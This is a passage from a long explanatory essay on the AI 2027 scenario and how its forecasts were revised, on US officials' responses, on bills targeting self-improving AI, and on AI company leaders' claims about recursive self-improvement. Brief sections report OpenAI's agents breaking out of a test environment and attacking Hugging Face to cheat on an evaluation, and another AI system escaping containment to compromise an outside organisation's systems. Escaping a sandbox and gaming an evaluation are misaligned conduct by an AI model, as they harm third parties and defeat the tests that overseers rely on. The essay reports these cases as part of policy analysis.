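| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

Take the second row. Human researchers would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At a constant 25 times normal speed, the work would take 0.76 years, or about nine months. At 250 times it would take four weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the multiplier climb exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work gets done, so the time is

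(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years,

or about three and a half months. That moves the median date from July to November 2027.

The 19 years come from a rule that equal gains in ability multiply the total research done by the same factor. They guess that by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, the field will have done the equivalent of ten years of research at its 2025 pace. Humans would need another five years to get AI from there to the level of the best researcher, so the total would grow by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15. The next jump is defined as twice as big, so the total has to grow by that factor twice, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the first jump took ten years instead of five, it would double the total to 20. The second jump would then have to double it twice more, to 80, which would take 60 years. With the same multipliers, the three and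 a half months would become eleven.

The multipliers are also rough. For the superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters first listed the ways it would save time and multiplied their guesses together, which gave 417. They thought this was too high, so they tried two methods based on surveys, which gave 26 and 24, and settled on 25. These two estimates aren't fully independent, because both use the same factor of 2.5 for the quality of the researchers, which comes from asking eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The forecasters also used the method that gave 417 to get the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder.

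One objection is that any work people still do at their old pace limits the speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI could also choose better experiments and so learn more from each one, even if it ran them no faster. This is a good reply in principle, but it depends on how much "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, is worth. In the forecasters' survey of the same eight people, the median answer was that taste alone would make a company of its best researchers about three times as fast as a company of median ones. The forecasters expect AI to go far beyond the human range, which no survey of humans can confirm.

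The assumptions in AI 2027 imply returns to research effort (r) of about 4, twice the figure from Aschenbrenner's rough calculation. Tom Davidson, whose economic model influenced the one behind AI 2027, had by then lowered his own estimate from 2 to 1.2. AI 2027 attributes the difference to intuitions about how much new abilities should count, as opposed to getting the same abilities from less compute.

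### The curve that reaches infinity

In the scenario, this process starts in March 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors initially set AGI in 2027 because that was his median estimate at the time, and they modelled the question in more detail later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) tried to predict when the superhuman coder would arrive, and the simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and faster from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months.

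Jurkovic put the horizon the superhuman coder would need at a month and a half, while Lifland put it at ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 15-minute horizon has to double about 16 times to reach ten years. If each doubling took 4.5 months, this would take until 2031 without any speed-up from AI.

They gave this steady exponential a probability of about a half. Most of the rest went to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After *n* doublings, the time elapsed in months is

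t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1.

Sixteen doublings now take about three years instead of six. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Yudkowsky described the same kind of series in 1996, with computer-run researchers fitting infinitely many doublings into four years.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, mainly of this curve. The date at which the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on how capable AI is at the start. Lowering the starting point in March 2025 from 15-minute tasks to 15-nanosecond tasks would delay the curve's arrival at ten-year tasks by only eight months. The model also kept the 10% fixed instead of trying a range of values. Titotal showed that many other curves fit the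 same few data points but lead to very different dates, and that the model did badly when run backwards to "predict" the past.

The forecasters responded in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. The backwards run had exposed a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. In one example from Lifland and Jurkovic, the multiplier halfway to the superhuman coder should have been 1.9, but the code gave 3.1. Fixing the bug delayed the median by about nine months. With all the corrections, the time-horizon method's forecast with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

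They kept the curve and decided they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. They also argue that long tasks have more in common than short ones do, because long tasks all depend on skills like planning and noticing mistakes. For an AI with those skills, going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

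The first argument shows at most that growth must speed up at some point. It doesn't show that this happens between 15 minutes and ten years, or that each doubling takes 10% less time. The choice matters a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced both of the original forecasts, switching Kokotajlo's settings to a plain exponential delays the automation of coding by five years, to 2034. (If horizons keep doubling every four months or so, as they have recently, even the plain exponential gets there in 2030.)

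### Why the title says 2027

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the years by which they put the chance at 50%, were later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, after they allowed for factors outside their models. A group of professional forecasters they consulted gave 2033.

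The front page originally mentioned this only in a footnote, and the team added a plainer note in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings". Kokotajlo's own median had slipped to 2028 before publication. According to a comment from the team under *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by then it was too late to move the whole story back a year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team tried to choose the most likely outcome on the big questions, then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely, such as exactly what goals the AI would have.

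### Later, then sooner

The new model of December 2025 put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. In the comparison with the largest gap, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming less help from AI along the way, partly because of the bug and partly because the old model had left out the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements. Slower growth in compute and staff added a year, and accounting for the compute that experiments need added another. Revised estimates, mostly about time horizons, added the fifth year. The AI Futures Project said its forecast changed more because of better modelling than because of new evidence.

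The same model weakened the case for a fast takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 30% less time than the last, which is an intelligence explosion. In the new model, with Lifland's median settings and only research taste improving, each doubling takes 20% more time than the last, so the feedback loop slows down unless more chips or better coding sustain it. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations, and Lifland put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%. This seems a bigger retreat than the change of dates, since the original scenario depends on the loop speeding up.

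The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software, which is a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

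The latest revision, from the summer of 2026, shortened the forecasts slightly further. Besides time horizons, the AI Futures Project now extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Coding uplift gets the most weight. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts the starting uplift at 2, assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and guesses that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 then takes uplift minus one a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. The starting uplift is uncertain, however, with estimates ranging from 1.04 to 4. If nothing else changes, the low estimate moves the date to the spring of 2030 and the high one to the autumn of 2027.

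Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer. But the methods aren't fully independent, because the same people guessed the inputs for each and fed them into the same larger model. The forecasters mostly avoided looking at results while choosing their inputs, but they admit they may have leaned towards the answer they already expected.

### Keeping score

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review by the scenario's own authors, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, and the latest figure from the AI Futures Project is 70–90%, depending on which measures it counts and how it combines them. At 75%, events that take two years in the scenario would take two years and eight months.

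They judge the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very close to what happened. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong, since the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. Their estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was close, as they now measure the gap at seven months. Of their measurable predictions, the one about public attention to AI was the furthest off.

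The authors assigned these grades themselves, and the grades cover only the easier part of the forecast, which extends trends in compute and test scores. AI 2027 warned that its predictions through 2026 were "substantially more grounded than what follows". Slightly slower progress than forecast so far is weak evidence about whether research will go 50 times faster once AI does it.

Even so, events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, so it did well compared with most forecasts of the period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too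 optimistic, and only slightly. A reader who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were close on four tests of AI ability. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's longer period includes most of 2026, so both results can be right.

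### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It begins in a world much like the first scenario's, but it recommends what to do instead of predicting what will happen. Alexander, who wrote some of it, outlines the plan in his Astral Codex Ten post.

The US and China agree to jointly control the supply of AI chips. They trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres that each country's inspectors can audit. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of the chips. It calculates that a government hiding the other 1.5% could reach its own intelligence explosion in a little over a decade, so the two countries keep developing AI under a shared limit on its abilities, which they raise in step during the early 2030s.

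In the mid-2030s they pause AI development once AI is as capable as the most brilliant humans. They keep these systems in sealed, closely watched data centres and set them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, once they are confident they have solved it, they give AI the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy.

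The plan assumes that the US makes only good decisions, though the group tried to have every other country behave realistically. It also depends on the agreement lasting more than a decade. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

*Plan A* still includes an intelligence explosion, soon after the handover in 2040. Alexander says that the date is only there to keep the story moving, and that if the AIs want until 2100 to be sure the explosion is safe, people should give them that time.

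## Which officials read this material, and what did they say and do?

US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read a paper that was almost certainly AI 2027. He didn't say that he believed it or that it had changed government policy. Accounts of how much AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* influenced Washington often don't distinguish between officials talking about superintelligence, reading a forecast, believing it, and changing policy because of it.

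### Vance and "the paper"

The remark comes from a podcast recorded in Rome the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural mass. *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, asked Vance how likely AI was to transform the economy during his term and how much he worried about its downsides. Douthat added that the podcast's previous guest had been prophesying "imminent AI-driven doom". That guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author. His episode, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), had come out six days before Vance's.

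Vance was calm about jobs. He said the US has more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, and he expected AI to give truck drivers better hours instead of putting them out of work. Douthat said this was slow change compared with the predictions, and Vance agreed. Vance worried more about teenagers getting attached to chatbots, about waking up "very soon" in a world with no cybersecurity, and about AI interfering with communications in space. He hadn't listened to the podcast, but he told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

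Vance was already listing his worries when he brought up the paper, so it isn't clear which of them, if any, came from it. He did not endorse its dates, its intelligence explosion or its account of how AI might develop its own goals. He expects slow economic change, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario.

Douthat's last question on AI was whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said, "I don't know." If America paused and the People's Republic of China (PRC) didn't, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI." He didn't say which he would choose. In AI 2027, a committee faces the same choice, with the leading Chinese company two months behind.

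Some people who follow the scenario saw Vance's answer as a failure because he went straight to the race with China, while others saw it as a success because a vice president had discussed a pause without dismissing it. The second group has a point, given how long Washington has treated new technologies as contests with China. But Douthat, not Vance, raised the idea of a pause, so the exchange is weak evidence of the paper's effect on Vance's thinking.

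Later accounts often shorten all this to "read by Vance". That is probably accurate, but it leaves out nearly everything he said.

### Vance in 2026

Vance had earlier compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, dangerous in the wrong hands and an "incredible" tool for liberty in the right ones. In 2026 his unease was more often moral or religious. In Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he objects to a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and calls using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". He had also told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions.

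In mid-September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace or stronger safeguards, Vance told reporters that Americans shouldn't be scared. Sunil (2026) reports in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* that Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Days later, CBN News said in the headline of *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) that Vance was warning of "Frankenstein".

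Vance spoke most clearly about loss of control at the end of that month, after a White House meeting with technology executives. According to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he complained of "doomerism" and said that AI taking over nuclear weapons and sending out killer robots was "just not gonna happen". He thought careless developers were a real danger, and called hacking the most obvious harmful use of the best models so far. He wanted to rely on competition, existing product liability rules and better cyber defence, and to add new regulation only if those failed.

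This is much more certain than "I don't know". In May 2025 he treated AI getting out of control as a possibility that a government might be unable to respond to. Sixteen months later he ruled out the film version, Skynet. Rejecting Skynet doesn't answer AI 2027, because Skynet is a caricature of its argument, in which the AI's main advantage is that it does the research. But it does show that reading the paper didn't commit him to its conclusions.

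Vance has moved in the other direction on economics. In December 2026, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported his warning that AI could bring extreme inequality and turn Americans into wage slaves, in *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026). It's unclear what policy would follow. In June 2026, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) that he wasn't surprised the administration had no plan for AI's effects on workers, since no other country seemed to have one either.

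### Other readers, and a Manhattan Project

Ivanka Trump praised *Situational Awareness* on X in September 2024, in the best-known public recommendation of it from anyone close to the White House. She had been an adviser in her father's first administration but held no office at the time. Her post shows that the essays had reached a presidential candidate's family, but not that the candidate himself had read them.

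The evidence about serving officials is mostly second-hand. Goldman reported that policymakers and national security officials passed the essays around, which is plausible, but we can't tell from such a report who read them, how much they read, or what they thought.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its leading recommendation. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI projects the highest priority for supplies.

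The recommendation resembles the government AGI project that Aschenbrenner had forecast five months earlier, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish that the commissioners got the idea from him. A body that studies competition with China could easily have thought of the Manhattan Project without help. The recommendation was not binding, and it didn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since a country might want to reach AGI first even if AI improved slowly afterwards. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the programme's purpose was to use AI for scientific research.

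### Hearings in Congress

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The witnesses included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe, and said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a government that lost control of its own systems could create an independent AI that every country would then have to deal with.

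That is close to the plot of AI 2027, published less than three months earlier. But the worry about losing control goes back to Good's proviso about docile machines, and the members could have picked it up from many places, including the witnesses. The hearing is good evidence that the vocabulary had reached Congress, but much weaker evidence of which texts introduced it there.

### Sacks's objection

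David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a post on X in August 2025. He wrote that the "doomer narratives" had rested on a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He argued that the opposite was happening, since the best models scored about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were starting to specialise. He thought this might be the best-case scenario for AI, because competition would keep any one company from holding all the power.

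Sacks was right about the competition, and it counts against a local takeoff, in which one company pulls far ahead early on. Chinese models with downloadable weights were still only months behind the best in 2026. But close competition is much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because a whole industry could speed up together without a runaway leader, as Hanson's old disagreement with Yudkowsky showed. Neither text predicted a takeoff by August 2025. AI 2027 has the leading companies still only months apart at that stage, so closely matched models are roughly what it forecast. Sacks's observation would be a stronger objection if it still held after AI had taken over most of the research.

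### Superintelligence becomes an official word

By September 2026 the administration constantly used the word "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump said in the week of the UN General Assembly that he would use it in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He added that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the US was far ahead of China. Federal agencies were told to make the same substitution. This usage covers even an ordinary chatbot, so a listener can no longer tell from the word whether an official expects AI to surpass people.

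On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it also covers protections against AI getting into systems it shouldn't, and that Trump planned to create a ten-person board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

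Trump had written earlier in the month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The accord goes somewhat further, more likely because the companies' leaders had spent weeks issuing public warnings than because of essays from 2024 and 2025.

### Rules in Europe and international reports

The EU addressed the subject before the US Congress did. A recital of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks to consider. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists the abilities to automate AI research and to self-improve among the capabilities that developers of the most advanced models should consider when they look for serious risks. A developer that signs the code commits to assessing and reducing those risks, including the risk of losing control of a model. Signing is voluntary,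 but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding. The code doesn't forbid companies from automating their research or limit how fast they may do so.

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 with the support of about 30 countries. The report describes the ability to develop AI as one of several abilities that could help a system escape human control. It reviews evidence for governments and is not binding. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models.

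### American bills to watch self-improvement

The most precise American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced in the summer of 2026. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists it as H.R. 10180. It concerns the agreements under which AI companies let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test models before release. The institute could sign such an agreement only if it met two conditions:

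- On request, the company must disclose how far AI helped to develop the model. Examples include figures the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of that work happened without human review, and the method behind the estimate.
- The tests must cover the model's ability to do AI research and development on its own.

The institute would also have to track how that ability changes over time. Despite its title, the bill describes what an AI system does instead of using the phrase "recursive self-improvement." That description is much easier to check. The disclosures would show how much AI helps researchers and how much it replaces them, but not directly whether progress is accelerating.

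The bill's main weakness is that the agreements are optional. A company that doesn't want to disclose its figures could decline to sign one, and the government would then learn less than it does now.

The office of Rep. George Whitesides writes in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the bill "responds directly" to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The sponsors also cite a recent case in which an AI system broke out of its test environment and compromised another organisation's live systems. In this case a text did lead to a bill, but the sponsors credit neither AI 2027 nor *Situational Awareness*.

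Republican senators have shown some interest too. In 2025 Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing an AI testing programme at the Energy Department. The department would have 360 days after the bill became law to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, with an analysis of risks such as self-replication and scheming, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In a letter supporting a June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity, Jim Banks urged federal agencies to evaluate AI that can improve itself without human oversight, according to a second-hand account in Leodex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*.

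A broader bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte would regulate advanced AI without singling out automated research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make weapons, committing cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Automated AI research isn't on that list. However, large developers would have to publish how they decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, which is relevant because an intelligence explosion would begin with models that a company uses on its own research. The bill went to committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

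### Bills to stop or limit it

In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a bill that would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own core goals, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's other provisions, based on a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The agency would license the training and release of advanced models, and independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

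Khanna said he based the plan on talks with AI safety groups, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The old argument about self-improving AI is therefore connected fairly directly to a proposal in Congress.

The effect of such a ban depends on how it defines "recursively self-improve". If the term covers any AI that helps to build its successor, the leading laboratories are already doing it, and the ban would stop much of their current work. If it covers only self-improvement with no human involved, a company could comply by having someone approve each step, even if that person understood little of it.

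Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar mainly targeted superintelligence itself. Their bill of 23 September 2026 would permanently ban it and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the definition includes AI that only matches human performance, it covers what most people call AGI. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison.

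Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

California may move sooner. A 2025 state law already requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 a state senator introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), published the same day, describes a measure from Attorney General Rob Bonta and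 Senator Josh Becker that would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement. The laboratories would also file monthly safety reports for independent verification, and the emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

A cap on compute targets the input that Aschenbrenner considered the most important bottleneck, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how much a model contributed to an idea. They would still have to decide which experiments count as self-improvement. A fixed share would also loosen quickly. At the rough growth rates in Google DeepMind's 2026 report, effective compute rises about 11-fold a year, or 1.8-fold a quarter, so the office would have to cut the permitted share by about 45% every three months to hold the effective compute for self-improvement steady.

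## What have AI company leaders said about AI that improves itself?

The bills in Congress and California target something that AI companies openly say they are working towards. Since June 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI have all said that AI is beginning to improve AI, though they haven't claimed that it can do so without people. They have variously described AI that assists researchers, announced a goal of automating research, and claimed that the loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI) has already begun.

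### Altman and Zuckerberg in 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started". As evidence, he cited scientists' reports that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he said he expected existing tools to help find better algorithms and build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that it wasn't the same as an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code".

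With that qualification, Altman was describing AI that assists researchers, though the phrase alone sounds like a claim that recursive self-improvement is already under way. He raised the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which would be an intelligence explosion, but he didn't say that it would happen. He also described a gentler "takeoff" than the hard takeoff of the older debates. He expected "one smooth curve", with people getting used to each new ability as it came.

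By July 2026, Sam Altman was saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that the remark came out just after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group objected that the agents were still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. Altman's remark is hard to classify because "singularity" has several meanings, and most don't require AI to design AI.

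In a public letter at the end of July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the bolder claim that self-improvement was already under way. He wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now but undeniably. The letter gave no example, so outsiders couldn't tell whether an AI had found a better training method or made minor changes to code.

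Two of Meta's own researchers soon argued for a different goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose building AI that does research together with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments, so that both improve. They call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and warn that it may take time to achieve fully.

### OpenAI's research intern

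In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Two months later, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

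On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. *Research acceleration* (2026), its post, defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition describes AI that assists researchers, and the rest of the post is consistent with it. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, and tasks of a few days presumably need at least as much help.

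Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) fairly criticises OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and grading the result itself. One of the headline figures is also easy to misread. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. This measures how long the agents run, not how much they find out, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported it as three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure better, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

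The automated researcher is a much harder target. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards having one by March 2028, but says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

OpenAI's chief scientist explained the company's reasons on the same day in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into RSI. He said OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The company could make its models better at mathematics, but it considers RSI and automated alignment research more urgent. But he stressed that greatly speeding up AI research might not be the right thing for the field to do collectively. He thought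 no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence against other AI. Kahn calls this circular because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. It seems more like the logic of an arms race. Building defences makes sense if someone else is going to build dangerous AI anyway, but if every company reasons like this, each one gives the others a reason to hurry.

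### Anthropic's forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the self-improvement loop had begun. He wrote that it was "gathering steam month by month" and that AI might be only a year or two from building its next generation autonomously. In March, Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok models that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop", according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

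The significance of such claims depends on how RSI is defined, and the leading companies don't share a definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the same reporters that a kind of RSI has gone on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. In that sense, RSI was under way before any of these leaders announced it, and the change is that AI now does more of the work. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, though that alone still amounts to assisting developers.

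In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Someone would tell the model to make a better version of itself, and it would do so alone. Clark also heads the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's wider effects. The institute's research agenda warns of a possible "intelligence explosion" and suggests a "fire drill" in which the leaders of laboratories, company boards and governments would practise responding to one. Axios remarked that the term, long confined to AI safety circles, now appeared in an official Anthropic document.

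Clark's forecast describes one successful handover, which wouldn't be an explosion unless progress also kept accelerating.

### The Institute's three futures

On 4 June 2026, the Institute published some of the detail promised in the research agenda on how AI speeds up Anthropic's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and Marina Favaro, defines RSI strictly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Clark and Favaro write that "We are not there yet" and that RSI is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

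They describe a division of labour. Anthropic's model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and it writes most of the company's code. People are still much better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Favaro and Clark see at least three ways this could develop:

| Future | What people do in AI research | What limits progress | The Institute's view |
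|---|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls and today's AI spreads | Supply the judgement that AI lacks | AI's poor judgement, or too few chips and too little power | Unlikely |
| Efficiency gains compound | Set directions and judge results | The steps that haven't sped up, such as human code review | Where the evidence points |
| Full RSI | Oversee and check a "virtual lab" run by AI | Compute, and how fast AI finds more efficient methods | Plausible if the trends continue |

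They doubt the trend will stall, because every ability they can measure is still improving. Even if it stalls, they expect that a 100-person company will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000 people. If the gains compound, the same company might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

They are least certain about alignment under full recursive self-improvement. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they found none. Alternatively, the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might grow with each generation and become harder to understand, until people lose control. Daily life could still change slowly because, for example, it takes decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

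Favaro and Clark argue that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude is good at. People still supply judgement, which may be the part of research that matters most. Favaro and Clark suggest that AI may eventually acquire this skill too, as it did with explaining jokes.

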